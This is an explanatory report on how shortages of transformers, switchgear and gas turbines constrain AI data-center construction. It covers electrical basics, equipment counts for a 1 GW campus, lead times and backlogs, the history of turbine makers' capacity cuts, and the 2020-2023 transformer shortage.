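# Shortages of transformers, switchgear and gas turbines as a limit on AI data centers

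## The equipment between a power plant and an AI chip

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the computers companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Electricity reaches those computers through transformers, which change its voltage, and switchgear, which routes current and cuts it off when something fails. Batteries and generators take over when the grid goes down, and some campuses also have their own gas turbines. From 2024 on, buyers reported waits of several years for some of these machines, and people in the industry began to ask whether the equipment would hold back the growth of AI. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University on the worry that a developer can finish a data center and still have no way to connect it to the grid.

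### Power, energy and voltage

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a campus that draws 1,000 MW for one hour uses 1,000 megawatt-hours. Shortages of electrical equipment mostly limit power rather than energy, because a transformer caps what a site can draw at any moment, however little the site uses over the year.

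Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Since power is voltage times current, the same power can travel as a small current at high voltage or a large current at low voltage. A wire loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Sending 1,000 MW over an ordinary three-wire circuit at 345,000 volts (345 kV) takes about 1,760 amperes in each wire. At 34.5 kV it takes ten times the current, and the same wires would lose a hundred times as much power. At 415 volts, a common level inside American data centers, it would take nearly 1.5 million amperes, which no practical cable could carry. Power therefore travels at high voltage for as long as possible, and the voltage is reduced in stages, with the last stage close to the computers.

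Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA) and not in megawatts. In an alternating-current system, voltage and current swing back and forth many times a second, and some equipment pulls current slightly out of step with the voltage. The out-of-step part delivers no useful power, but it heats the transformer's copper all the same, and the transformer has to be big enough for it. Engineers call the useful share the power factor:

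MVA needed = MW delivered ÷ power factor

In practice the gap is about 5%, and data-center operators often allow 10% to be safe, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024).

### What each device does

The chain starts at the power plant with a step-up transformer, which raises the generator's output to the voltage of the transmission lines. Without it, the plant could not send its output any useful distance. In a transformer, alternating current in one copper coil makes a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil. The voltage rises if the second coil has more turns than the first and falls if it has fewer. A steel core carries the field between the coils. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up to carry magnetism with little loss. Few mills make this steel,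 which is one reason for the long waits for transformers.

High-voltage circuit breakers stand at both ends of the line. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the large current of a short circuit within a fraction of a second. Without one, a single fault could wreck the transformer behind it and disturb the grid for nearby customers, so no utility would supply power to a large site that lacked a breaker.

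At the campus, a substation transformer brings the voltage back down to medium voltage, which *Modeling Framework for Data Center* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) gives as 13.8 to 34.5 kV. Large data centers usually connect to lines at 138, 230 or 345 kV because lower-voltage lines cannot carry more than 100 MW to one place, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The biggest sites add another transformer stage. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, for example, will draw power through a new 500/230 kV substation, according to *Hype or Hyperscale*, a survey of three very large projects by the grid-data company Grid Status. Manufacturers generally build substation transformers to order because each transmission line has its own characteristics.

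The power then goes to medium-voltage switchgear, metal cabinets containing breakers, switches and meters that split the supply among the buildings. If a cable fails, the switchgear cuts off only that cable. Without it, one fault would black out the whole campus, and technicians could not safely isolate equipment for repair.

A distribution transformer beside each computer hall lowers medium voltage to the 415 or 480 volts that the building uses. It is typically rated at 2.5 or 3 MVA. Factories, hospitals and shopping centers use the same sizes, so these transformers are much easier to buy than a custom substation transformer.

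The next component is the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, a bank of batteries with electronics that respond within about ten milliseconds. Servers need it because they tolerate little variation in voltage. Under the industry's standard tolerance curve, which Talukdar and colleagues reproduce, a supply below 70% of normal voltage counts as an outage, and a surge to 120% is acceptable for only three milliseconds. The batteries typically last five to ten minutes, long enough for the backup generators to start. A diesel engine starts in 10 to 30 seconds, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*, and Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that generators reach full output in about a minute. Sites commonly store enough fuel for one or two days.

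Finally, the rack power supply turns alternating current into the direct current that electronics need, and converters on the circuit board lower the voltage further. Texas Instruments' *Data centers evolve to meet AI's massive power needs* (2025) describes a traditional layout in which power enters the hall at 480 volts, leaves the rack supply at 12 volts, and reaches the chip at under one volt.

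A chip needs transformers, breakers and a rack supply, but it can run without a UPS or a generator. *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (Ross and Follum, 2026) describes cryptocurrency-mining sites that have neither because their owners can tolerate interruptions. Meta has dropped the central UPS at some newer sites and puts batteries in the racks, which saves money but exposes the computers to more of the grid's disturbances. The owner or the customer sets the backup requirement, and an owner who is short of generators can in principle relax it. A site cannot do without its substation transformer, though some newer power layouts remove stages further down the chain.

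### Counting the equipment for 1,000 MW

A campus that draws 1,000 MW, including cooling, at a power factor of 0.95 needs about 1,053 MVA of transformer capacity (1,000 ÷ 0.95) at each stage where the voltage changes.

Four substation transformers of 300 MVA each are enough (1,200 MVA), but if one fails, the other three can carry only 900 MVA, or 855 MW, and the owner may wait years for a replacement. The sensible purchase is therefore five, including one spare, an arrangement engineers call N+1. Each is a large power transformer, a class that usually starts at 100 MVA.

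Further down the chain, the site needs 351 distribution transformers of 3 MVA each (1,053 ÷ 3). If backup has to cover the full load, it also needs 334 diesel generators of 3 MW each. Ross and Follum put a large UPS unit at about 1 MVA, so a campus with central UPS systems would need about a thousand of them. All these figures exclude redundancy, and many designs double the UPS capacity.

The best public comparison for this design is the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI runs computers owned by Oracle. *Abilene Data Center Development*, a project page by the contractor Mortenson, describes a 1 GW, 345 kV substation with five main power transformers and an in-service spare. It does not give the transformers' ratings. If the spare is one of the five, the other four would each have to carry at least 263 MVA at full load, so 300 MVA is a reasonable guess for each one's rating.

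Other designers use more and smaller transformers. Salas O'Brien's *Data Center Substation*, an engineering firm's account of a project in Indiana, describes 672 MVA from twelve transformers of 56 MVA each, fed at 138 kV. The 1,000 MW campus would need 19 transformers of that size, not counting spares. None would count as a large power transformer, so the buyer would be in a different queue, but the campus would need more land and more breakers. The figure of five transformers per gigawatt therefore applies to one design among several.

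The count of 351 distribution transformers looks somewhat low. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated from aerial images that one Microsoft building has 48 MW of computing equipment in five halls, each with four transformers of about 3 MVA and four matching generators. That is 20 transformers, or about 417 per 1,000 MW of computing equipment. The comparison isn't exact because the 48 MW excludes cooling, but it suggests that redundancy and cooling push the real number well above 351.

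In April 2026, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast that the biggest data-center operators in the United States could need nearly 9,400 padmount transformers (distribution transformers in a locked cabinet on a concrete pad) by 2030, up from about 1,500 in 2025, according to Energy Central's *US data center electrical equipment market surges to $65B, reshaping industry dynamics*. At 351 transformers per gigawatt, that is an increase from roughly 4 GW of new load to 27 GW.

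Backup power equipment varies from site to site even more than transformers do. Abilene has ten gas turbines where another site would have rows of diesel engines. Grid Status puts their capacity at 36.8 MW each, or 368 MW in total, less than half of what the campus's computers alone can draw.

### The critical path

A data center can start operating only when its last essential item is in place. Each item's completion date is its order date plus the time for delivery and installation, and the latest of these dates is the opening date. Project managers call the sequence of tasks that sets this date the critical path.

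As a result, the item with the longest wait may not be the one that delays the project. Suppose a site will be ready for its electrical equipment in week 130. The developer orders transformers in week 0 with a 128-week wait, and they arrive on time. But the developer leaves the switchgear until week 100, because the wait is only 44 weeks. It arrives in week 144, and the site opens 14 weeks late because of a part that makes up a small fraction of the project's cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline built from satellite images and company statements, puts the capital cost at about $3.9 billion per building, including computers. One late line of switchgear can leave an entire building idle. Salas O'Brien's engineers, brought in after an earlier contractor had fallen behind, had to expedite switchgear, control buildings and relay panels.

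Ending a shortage may therefore not make a data center open any sooner. If the transformers are ten weeks late and the building is twelve weeks late, the site would not have opened earlier had the transformers arrived on time. Anyone who blames a delay on equipment has to show that the rest of the project was ready.

At the Abilene campus, for example, an older 200 MW substation served the first two buildings, and the first was running by late September 2025. The rest of the campus depended on a 1 GW substation whose permanent transformers would not all arrive in time. Mortenson installed three temporary ones, energized the first transformer on December 19, 2025, and had the whole substation live by March 10, 2026. It then began swapping in the permanent units, a job expected to finish in October 2026. Epoch AI's estimates put the third and fourth buildings in operation by late May, the fifth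 and sixth by September 10 and the last two around November 1. In late July, with the substation apparently complete, crews were still fitting out four buildings. The permanent transformers were about seven months late, but by summer they were not holding up the campus. A developer with less money might not have found three spare transformers of that size.

### Lead times, backlogs and reservations

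The lead time of a piece of equipment is the time from a firm order to delivery. A quoted lead time is the seller's estimate on the day of the order, while the realised lead time is the actual time, known only on delivery. A transformer ordered in mid-2025 with a quoted lead time of 128 weeks should arrive near the end of 2027, so no one can yet check that quote. Most published figures aren't clearly identified as quoted or realised.

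A manufacturer's backlog is the equipment that customers have ordered under firm contract but the factory has not yet delivered. A slot reservation is a weaker commitment, in which the customer pays to hold a future place in the production schedule and signs the firm order later, or perhaps never. Press reports often combine the two. For example, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives a 100 GW "backlog" of gas turbines at the manufacturer GE Vernova in early 2026, then a forecast of at least 110 GW of "orders and slot reservations" by the end of the year. Readers can't tell how much of either number is under firm contract.

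A factory's lead time is roughly its backlog divided by its annual output, so one with 300 transformers on order and an output of 100 a year will quote about three years. But some of those orders may be duplicates. A developer worried about the wait may order the same five transformers from two manufacturers, planning to keep whichever set comes first and cancel the other. Both factories then count five transformers in their backlogs, although the developer needs only five in total. If a third of the 300 orders are duplicates that are later cancelled, the queue shrinks to 200 and the remaining buyers wait closer to two years. Until the cancellations come, other buyers see the long quotes and order early or order twice, which makes the quotes even longer.

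Something similar has already happened with pole-top transformers, the small cans on street poles. Many American utilities stockpiled them during 2022 and 2023. According to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, the stockpiles then took much of the pressure off manufacturers, and lead times began to fall. Stockpiling is different from double ordering, but it affects a factory's order book in much the same way.

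There is less evidence for data-center equipment. Giga Energy, which sells transformers and benefits when buyers feel urgency, says developers who start looking late end up trying to buy equipment from canceled orders. So some orders are canceled, but we don't know how many. Deposits and cancellation fees make duplicate firm orders expensive, so duplicates are probably more common among reservations and informal inquiries.

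Order books can also include turbines ordered before anyone has signed a contract to buy their electricity. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub, reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

### Current lead times

Many of the lead times quoted are older than they appear. The most common one, 128 weeks for a power transformer, comes from a Wood Mackenzie survey of the second quarter of 2025, which Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* and Power Magazine both report. The Next Web and Global Data Center Hub still gave it as the current average in 2026. It was ten weeks shorter than the previous quarter's figure.

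Two newer estimates of transformer waits are compatible, because one gives a maximum and the other gives minimums. pv magazine USA (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy PwC for waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. A developer ordering a custom 345 kV transformer should probably plan on at least two and a half years and treat four as a real possibility.

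Power Magazine found that distribution transformers had become easier to get by 2025. Giga Energy responds that Power Magazine's average includes many types that data centers don't use, and that the three-phase padmount units data centers need still take more than 40 weeks to get.

| Device | Lead time | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformer | 143 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
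| Power transformer, all sizes | 128 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Power transformer, all sizes | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | 2026 | Rystad Energy |
| High-capacity transformer | Up to four years | May 2026 | PwC, in pv magazine USA |
| Largest power transformers | Three to five years | 2026 | The Next Web |
| Three-phase padmount transformer | Over 40 weeks | About 2026 | Giga Energy, a seller |
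| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Switchgear, some suppliers | Production full through 2028 | 2026 | The Next Web |

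## Why gas turbine makers cut capacity before 2021

GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova was part of General Electric (GE) until 2024, and Siemens Energy was part of Siemens until 2020. Turbine orders collapsed after a boom in the early 2000s and fell sharply again in the 2010s. GE and Siemens cut thousands of jobs each time, and the experience made both turbine makers wary when data-center developers and utilities began ordering in large numbers after 2024.

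### How a heavy-duty turbine works

Heavy-duty gas turbines generate electricity in power stations, and the biggest models produce several hundred megawatts. Rows of spinning blades in the compressor squeeze air to around twenty times atmospheric pressure. In the combustor, natural gas mixes with the air and burns. The hot gas then expands through more rows of blades and turns a shaft, the rotor, which drives both the compressor and the electrical generator. The compressor typically uses more than half of the power, and the generator gets the rest. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust, which is still at about 600°C, to make steam for a second turbine.

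Hotter gas yields more electricity from the same fuel. In the newest models, the gas reaches the first row of turbine blades at about 1,600°C, above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields their surface. Manufacturers cast many of these blades as single crystals, since hot metal under stress tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. On an American grid the rotor turns 3,600 times a minute, so each large blade pulls on it with a force of many tonnes.

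Mistakes in these parts are expensive. GE (2018) told investors it had set aside $240 million in one quarter for a problem with the first-row blades of two of its largest turbine models, and expected to spend a similar amount again replacing them.

### Why so few companies make them

In 2015, the European Commission found that only four companies sold a full range of heavy-duty gas turbines worldwide: GE, Siemens, Alstom of France, and Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems, which Mitsubishi Heavy Industries controlled. A fifth, Ansaldo of Italy, had a narrower range and a smaller research program. According to Modern Power Systems, the Commission's explanation was that research, testing and manufacturing all require large investments before the first sale. A newcomer would also have to persuade a utility to risk a power station on a design with no operating record.

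Maintenance gives the established makers another advantage. A combined-cycle plant is designed to last 25 to 30 years, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (EIA, 2025). The hot parts wear out much sooner, and owners usually sign long contracts with the manufacturer to inspect and replace them. At the start of 2003, GE had agreements covering 1,452 gas turbines at 582 sites (GE, 2003). A few months later it valued its multi-year service contracts at $28.6 billion, more than its energy business sold in all of 2002.

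Service income can make the sale of a turbine almost secondary. On the 2018 call, the analyst Scott Davis said GE was willing to sell turbines at a big loss, hoping to earn the money back on spare parts. GE's new chief executive, Lawrence Culp, didn't dispute this and replied that almost everything about the power business was open to change.

### The American boom of 1999 to 2002

In the late 1990s, federal and state governments opened much of the American electricity industry to competition. This let independent companies build "merchant" plants, which sell power at market prices without a regulated utility's guaranteed customers. They mostly chose gas because combined-cycle plants were cheap and quick to build, and gas cost about $2.50 per million British thermal units at the start of 2000, according to Power Magazine.

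*Competitive Electricity Markets and Investment in New Generating Capacity* (Joskow, 2006) gives the resulting growth. The table shows Joskow's figures alongside the results of GE's energy business, from GE's accounts for 2003.

| Year | New US generating capacity | GE energy revenue | GE energy profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10.5 GW | $11.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2000 | 23.5 GW | $15.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
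| 2001 | 48 GW | $21.0 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 2002 | 55 GW | $23.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 2003 | 50 GW | $19.1 billion | $4.1 billion |

From 2000 to 2003, US developers added about 177 GW of generating capacity, nearly all of it gas-fired. This was equal to 23% of the country's total capacity in 1996.

The United States had far too much gas-fired generating capacity. Owners had expected to run their combined-cycle plants 50 to 70% of the time, but in 2003 the plants ran only about 34% of the time, according to *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (EIA, 2011). Electricity demand had grown slowly and gas had become more expensive. Simple gas turbine plants, which run mainly at times of peak demand, also did badly. Joskow reproduces estimates for PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, that a new plant of this kind would have earned an average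 of about $27,500 per megawatt a year between 1999 and 2005, but needed $70,000 to $80,000 to cover its fixed costs. He attributes much of this kind of shortfall to market rules and operating practices that kept prices too low in the hours when power was scarcest.

The merchant companies ran short of money and began to cancel turbine orders. In January 2002, Mirant arranged an option to cancel all its remaining turbines, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Mirant cancels turbines, expects "significant" charge* (2002). In May, the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's named eight power companies that could face a cash crisis if their ratings fell. Calpine, one of the biggest buyers, renegotiated its contracts in February 2003 so that it could cancel 87 gas turbines, according to ECOreporter's *Calpine cuts capital commitments by $3.4 billion* (2003).

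The downturn came faster than GE had forecast. In December 2001 its chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that turbine orders might decline a "little" the following year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). Seven months later, GE (2002) forecast that its American orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more within two years. Its worldwide sales of large gas turbines fell from 362 in 2002 to 208 in 2003.

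Cancellation fees partly made up for the lost orders. After associated costs, GE collected $0.9 billion in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003, about a seventh of its energy profit in each year. But each fee was a single payment and did not replace the lost factory work. The United States added 57 GW of gas plants in 2002, but only about 8.5 GW a year from 2006 to 2012, based on averages from EIA (2014).

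### The second collapse

Sales elsewhere sustained the makers for a while. Customers worldwide bought 249 large turbines in 2011, according to a Siemens executive cited in AJOT's *Siemens Slashes Jobs Amid Double-Whammy Power, Wind Slumps*. GE expected gas power to keep growing and in 2015 bought Alstom's power business for about $10 billion, partly for the chance to service turbines made by other companies. Power Magazine's *GE Clears Final Hurdles for Acquisition of Alstom* reported that the European Commission approved the purchase only on condition that Alstom sell central parts of its heavy-duty turbine business to Ansaldo.

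Orders fell soon afterwards, as wind and solar power got cheaper and utilities in rich countries built few large plants of any kind. Siemens (2017) estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 turbines of more than 100 MW a year, while demand would settle at around 110, little more than a quarter of that capacity. Siemens alone could build about 150 a year, more than the expected demand of the whole world.

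Siemens published the estimate while announcing job cuts, so it had a reason to emphasize the surplus. The 400 was also "technical" capacity, which is what the factories could make with enough workers and parts, and actual output might have been well below that. But Siemens counted only a little more than 120 orders worldwide in 2017, according to COMPRESSORtech2's *Siemens Restructuring Power And Gas* (2017). Even if true capacity had been only 250, about half of it would have been idle.

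Siemens planned to cut about 6,900 jobs, 6,100 of them in its power-and-gas businesses. Three weeks later, GE (2017) announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs in its power division. The Wall Street Journal's *Cost-reduction effort in struggling business is part of new CEO's broader reorganization* (2017) reports that this was nearly 18% of the division's workforce and that GE had admitted misjudging the market.

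In October 2018, GE wrote down the goodwill of its power businesses by $22 billion. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays above the value of the assets it can identify, and most of the write-down came from the Alstom deal. The write-down didn't use any cash or close any factories, but it showed shareholders that GE had paid far too much for a bigger share of a shrinking market. The power division lost $631 million that quarter, and GE cut its dividend from 12 cents a share to one cent.

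Siemens spun off its energy business as Siemens Energy in September 2020, and GE did the same with GE Vernova in 2024. Each new company had to answer to investors for its own results, without profits from trains or jet engines to offset a bad decade in turbines.

### Factories, workers and suppliers

Damage to production is harder to measure than damage to profits. In 2002 GE planned to eliminate 2,500 jobs, including about 1,000 at Greenville, South Carolina, and 1,000 at Schenectady, New York. Greenville mattered most because the plant shipped 244 of the 323 heavy-duty turbines that GE counted that year. GE also moved generator production from Pensacola, Florida, to Schenectady and had the Pensacola plant make wind turbine blades instead.

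Possibly a third of the workers GE was laying off were eligible for early retirement, being 55 or older with at least 25 years of service, according to EEPower's *GE Power Systems to cut 1000 jobs*. GE could call back younger workers if orders recovered, but these experienced workers would have been hard to replace.

In 2017 Siemens proposed closing its sites at Görlitz, with about 720 jobs, and Leipzig, with about 200. It was also considering selling its Erfurt site, and planned to cut about 640 jobs at Mülheim and 1,800 in the United States. These were opening positions for talks with employee representatives, so Siemens was not certain to carry them out in full. Job cuts are also an imprecise measure of lost turbine capacity. GE's 12,000 job cuts included office staff as well as production workers, and its proposal to cut 1,400 jobs in Switzerland involved no site closures.

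Less is known about the suppliers that cast blades and forge rotors. Many of them also serve jet engine makers, so they had other customers when turbine orders fell sharply. A turbine maker that wants to expand has to win that capacity back, so its suppliers may limit production more than its own factory space does.

### The economic case for restraint

Capacity discipline means adding less production capacity than current orders would fill, to avoid a glut later. The argument for it is that a factory can last for decades, while the American boom added more than 45 GW a year for only three years. If a new production line had taken three years to build, one approved in early 2000 would have opened in 2003, as GE's sales were falling by 43%.

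A turbine maker cares much more about how long a boom will last than about how big it is. Suppose a maker spends $500 million on a line that takes three years to build and can then produce 20 more turbines a year. If the maker earns $10 million on each turbine after paying for labor and materials, the line earns $200 million a year at full capacity. If orders stay high for five years, the line runs full for two and earns $400 million, which is $100 million less than it cost. If orders stay high for ten years, it runs full for seven and makes a profit of $900 million. These numbers are invented and leave out interest.

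Turbine makers had little reason in the 2010s to expect a long period of strong demand. In 2014 the EIA projected that the United States would add less than 9 GW a year of generating capacity of all kinds from 2017 to 2022. New gas plants were still rare in 2024, when only one combined-cycle unit, with a capacity of 98 MW, started up in the country. A maker that had kept idle production lines fully staffed after 2017 would have paid for them for at least seven years before American demand returned.

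Service contracts make it easier for turbine makers to wait out a fall in equipment sales. In the third quarter of 2018, GE's revenue from new gas power equipment fell by 55%, but its revenue from servicing power plants fell by only 4%. Makers also earn less from the plants they have already supplied if too many new ones are built. The existing plants run less, so they wear less and need fewer spare parts, and owners who go bankrupt can't pay for maintenance.

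But service income can also give makers a reason to sell as many turbines as possible, even cheaply, because each one may bring in decades of maintenance work. GE expected its service business to grow after 2002 because it had nearly doubled its installed base of heavy-duty turbines in four years. Service income therefore explains how makers could afford to wait, but it gave them little reason to build fewer turbines.

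### Did the makers profit from scarcity?

Another explanation is that a few large companies earn more when turbines are scarce. For example, a maker that sold 50 turbines a year for $60 million each, at a cost of $50 million each, would make a profit of $500 million. If it built ten more and the market price fell to $58 million, it would make $8 million on each of 60 turbines, or $480 million, before paying for the new factory. A small rival that went from five turbines to 15 would lower the price by the same amount, but its profit would rise from $50 million to $120 million, so it would expand. Limiting capacity is therefore profitable for the big makers only if small rivals are unlikely to expand much.

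The turbine industry fits that description fairly well. The European Commission thought profit margins on heavy-duty turbines looked higher than those on related equipment such as steam turbines, according to Modern Power Systems' *Commission opens investigation into GE's acquisition of Alstom's energy businesses*. GE had already bought a heavy-duty turbine business from Alstom in 1999, before the 2015 deal.

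Turbines weren't scarce before 2021, so scarcity doesn't explain the cuts well. Siemens complained of worldwide overcapacity and falling prices, and GE's power division was losing money. Companies in that position would shrink regardless of how many competitors they had.

The earlier boom doesn't fit the scarcity explanation either. With demand at a record, GE, the market leader, shipped as many turbines as it could. Higher sales volume added $2.2 billion to its energy revenue in 2002, while higher prices added only $0.2 billion. The industry has since become more concentrated and its managers have lived through two slumps, so they might not make the same choice again. Their behavior after 2024, when orders exceeded production and prices rose, is a better test of the explanation.

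## The transformer shortage of 2020 to 2023

Transformers ran short in the United States before AI data centers bought many of them. In June 2022, President Joe Biden invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 to try to raise American production of transformers. Almost six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the rush to build AI data centers.

Data centers of all kinds made up a small part of demand at the time. *Distribution Transformer Demand* (2024), a report by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a federal research center, estimates that the United States adds or replaces 62.5 to 105 GW of distribution transformer capacity each year. Using a forecast by the International Energy Agency, NREL puts the capacity of transformers dedicated to data centers at 57 GW in 2022 and 74 GW in 2026, an increase of about 4 GW a year, or 4 to 7% of all the capacity added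 or replaced annually. The forecast came out before developers had started most of the largest AI campuses, so it is a better guide to 2022 and 2023 than to later years. The estimate also leaves out large power transformers.

### How a factory builds a large power transformer

A transformer's buyer first specifies the voltages, noise limit, acceptable energy losses and impedance, which determines how much current flows in a short circuit. Engineers then design the coils, insulation and cooling, and the factory usually waits for the buyer to approve the drawings before ordering materials. A repeat order can skip much of this, but utilities rarely use the same specifications. In *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, Wood Mackenzie analysts Chopra and Boucher count custom specifications among the reasons for long waits.

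Workers build a transformer's core from thousands of sheets of grain-oriented steel, each about a quarter of a millimeter thick. Thin, coated sheets keep stray currents small, and the sheets overlap at the corners so that the magnetic field passes between them with little loss. Machines cut the sheets and can do some of the stacking.

Winding the coils takes much more manual skill. A winder guides paper-wrapped copper onto a large cylinder, often for weeks. Parallel strands must swap places at set points to share the current evenly, and a loose turn could shift under the forces of a short circuit. New winders need many months of practice before they can do this alone. The crew then lowers the finished coils over the legs of the core and closes the core at the top.

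Paper and pressboard insulation absorbs water from the air, which weakens it. The factory therefore heats the assembly in a vacuum oven until moisture falls to around 0.5% of the insulation's weight. This takes days for a large unit, because water leaves thick pressboard slowly and too much heat would damage the paper. The crew then seals the assembly in a steel tank, pumps out the air and lets in tens of thousands of liters of oil, which insulates the coils and carries away heat. The oil needs more time to soak in, because a leftover bubble can start an electrical discharge.

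In the test bay, engineers measure losses and temperatures and apply voltage pulses that imitate lightning to the coils. For a 345 kV transformer, these pulses reach around a million volts. A transformer that fails may need a new coil and a second round of drying. If it passes, the factory drains its oil and removes its outer parts for shipping. Even without oil it can weigh well over 100 tons, so it travels by special railcar or multi-axle trailer over a route that can bear the weight. A crew at the site reassembles it, refills it and tests it again.

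Standard designs would shorten the first step, and machines can speed up making the core. Winding, drying and testing are harder to speed up. Training more winders is slow, and extra workers don't dry the pressboard any faster. If a factory has one test bay and each transformer occupies it for a week, it can ship only about 50 a year, however many winders it hires.

### Lead times and prices

Power transformers took about 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and averaged 120 weeks in 2024, according to Chopra and Boucher. EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* (2025) dates the rise above 100 weeks to 2023. Most of the extra time was spent waiting for a place in the factory. If design and manufacture take 35 weeks, for example, that wait grew from 15 weeks to 85, more than five times as long.

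Smaller transformers became scarce too. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) told the Department of Energy that waits had been 60 days a couple of years earlier, and that some manufacturers had stopped taking orders. NREL's *Major Drivers of Long-Term Distribution Transformer Demand*, an earlier 2024 report, gives waits of up to two years, four times as long as before 2022. That implies a wait of about six months before 2022, rather than 60 days, but both figures could be right because NREL is describing the long end of the range.

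| Measure | Start | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer lead time | About 50 weeks in 2021 | Over 100 weeks from 2023, about 120 in 2024 | Chopra and Boucher; EE Power |
| Distribution transformer lead time | 60 days for rural cooperatives | Up to two years | NRECA; NREL |
| Average transformer price | January 2020 | 60 to 80% higher by 2024 | Chopra and Boucher |
| Grain-oriented electrical steel price | January 2020 | About double by 2024 | Chopra and Boucher |
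| Copper price | January 2020 | About 50% higher by 2024 | Chopra and Boucher |

Some utilities reported far larger price increases. NREL's earlier report mentions prices up by as much as four to nine times in three years, while its abstract gives five to six times in two years. These are the worst cases, perhaps for urgent purchases, and Wood Mackenzie's averages are a better guide to what most buyers paid.

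Manufacturers also began to earn much more on each sale. Wood Mackenzie found that margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020, to about 20% of the purchase price, while prices had risen by 70 to 75% or more. If a transformer's price rose from $1 million in 2020 to $1,725,000 in 2024, and the margin rose from 5% to 20% of the price, the manufacturer's margin grew from $50,000 to $345,000. That growth accounts for about 40% of the price increase, or about 36% if Wood Mackenzie means that margins quadrupled in dollars and not as a share of the price. Either way, materials, labor and other costs account for most of the increase, but margins explain why transformers kept getting more expensive after steel prices had begun to ease.

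### What caused the shortage

The shortage began with the pandemic. According to Chopra and Boucher, manufacturers expected fewer orders, and producers of core steel and copper slowed production. When orders grew instead, the mills and factories struggled to catch up. In June 2022 the American Public Power Association, the trade group for city-owned utilities, blamed the pandemic and other factors for shortages of distribution transformers, smart meters, wire materials and skilled labor in its *Statement on President Biden Using Defense Production Act to Boost Supply*. Manufacturers and utilities interviewed by NREL also said that factories found it hard to recruit, train and keep workers.

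Waits for transformers were still getting longer in 2024, which pandemic disruption can't explain. Demand had grown by then, and manufacturers had been slow to add capacity. Chopra and Boucher note that a transformer factory can take decades to break even. Companies with full order books and high margins had little reason to risk building one. GE and Siemens had become similarly cautious after turbine orders collapsed twice.

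Wind, solar and battery projects probably added the most new demand for large transformers. Every wind or solar farm needs a step-up transformer, and US demand for these rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116% for other power transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles*. Wood Mackenzie attributes the step-up surge to renewables. The figures include two years of the AI boom, but a data center needs a step-up transformer only if it generates its own power. In October 2023, pv magazine's *Transformer shortages* reported that transformers had replaced batteries as the main bottleneck for energy-storage projects.

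Old age is a weaker explanation. More than half of US distribution transformers are over 33 years old by one NREL estimate, and DTE Energy in Detroit puts the average age of its substation transformers at 41 years, about as long as it expects them to last. But lightly loaded transformers in mild climates can run for more than 50 years. Replacing aging transformers also adds demand steadily, so it can't account for a sudden jump in 2021 or 2022.

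A storm can be disastrous for one utility but barely affect national demand for transformers. In 2021, Hurricane Ida damaged nearly 6,000 transformers in the territory of Entergy, a Southern utility. Americans install 1.5 to 2.4 million distribution transformers a year, so replacing all 6,000 would have taken at most 0.4% of a year's installations. NREL estimates that hurricane replacements make up more than 1% of annual shipments, though it has little data on wildfires, lightning and winter storms.

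Electric cars and heat pumps had only begun to affect transformer demand by 2023, but some utilities were already preparing for them by raising their smallest transformer size from 10 or 15 kVA to 25 kVA. This change raises demand for steel and copper even if the number of transformers stays the same.

### NREL's forecast to 2050

NREL's two 2024 reports tried to estimate how many distribution transformers the country will need. Nobody has an exact count of those in service, because more than 3,000 utilities own most of them. The last major national study, in 1994, estimated more than 50 million. NREL estimates 60 to 80 million, and infers the transformers' ages from federal surveys of when homes and commercial buildings were built.

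The model then moves forward a year at a time. It adds transformers for new customers, estimates each customer's peak demand and works out how heavily the existing transformers are loaded. Heavier loads make a transformer hotter and wear out its insulation, so the model gives it an "effective age" above its real one. A standard formula, the Weibull function, turns that age into a failure rate:

failure rate at age *t* = (*k* ÷ *λ*) × (*t* ÷ *λ*)^(*k* − 1)

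Here *λ* sets the typical lifetime and *k* sets how steeply failures rise with age. If *k* were 3, a 30-year-old transformer with an effective age of 36 would fail 44% more often than one with an effective age of 30, because (36 ÷ 30)² = 1.44. In the model, utilities replace failed units with ones of the same size or larger, and repair and reuse some of the failed units.

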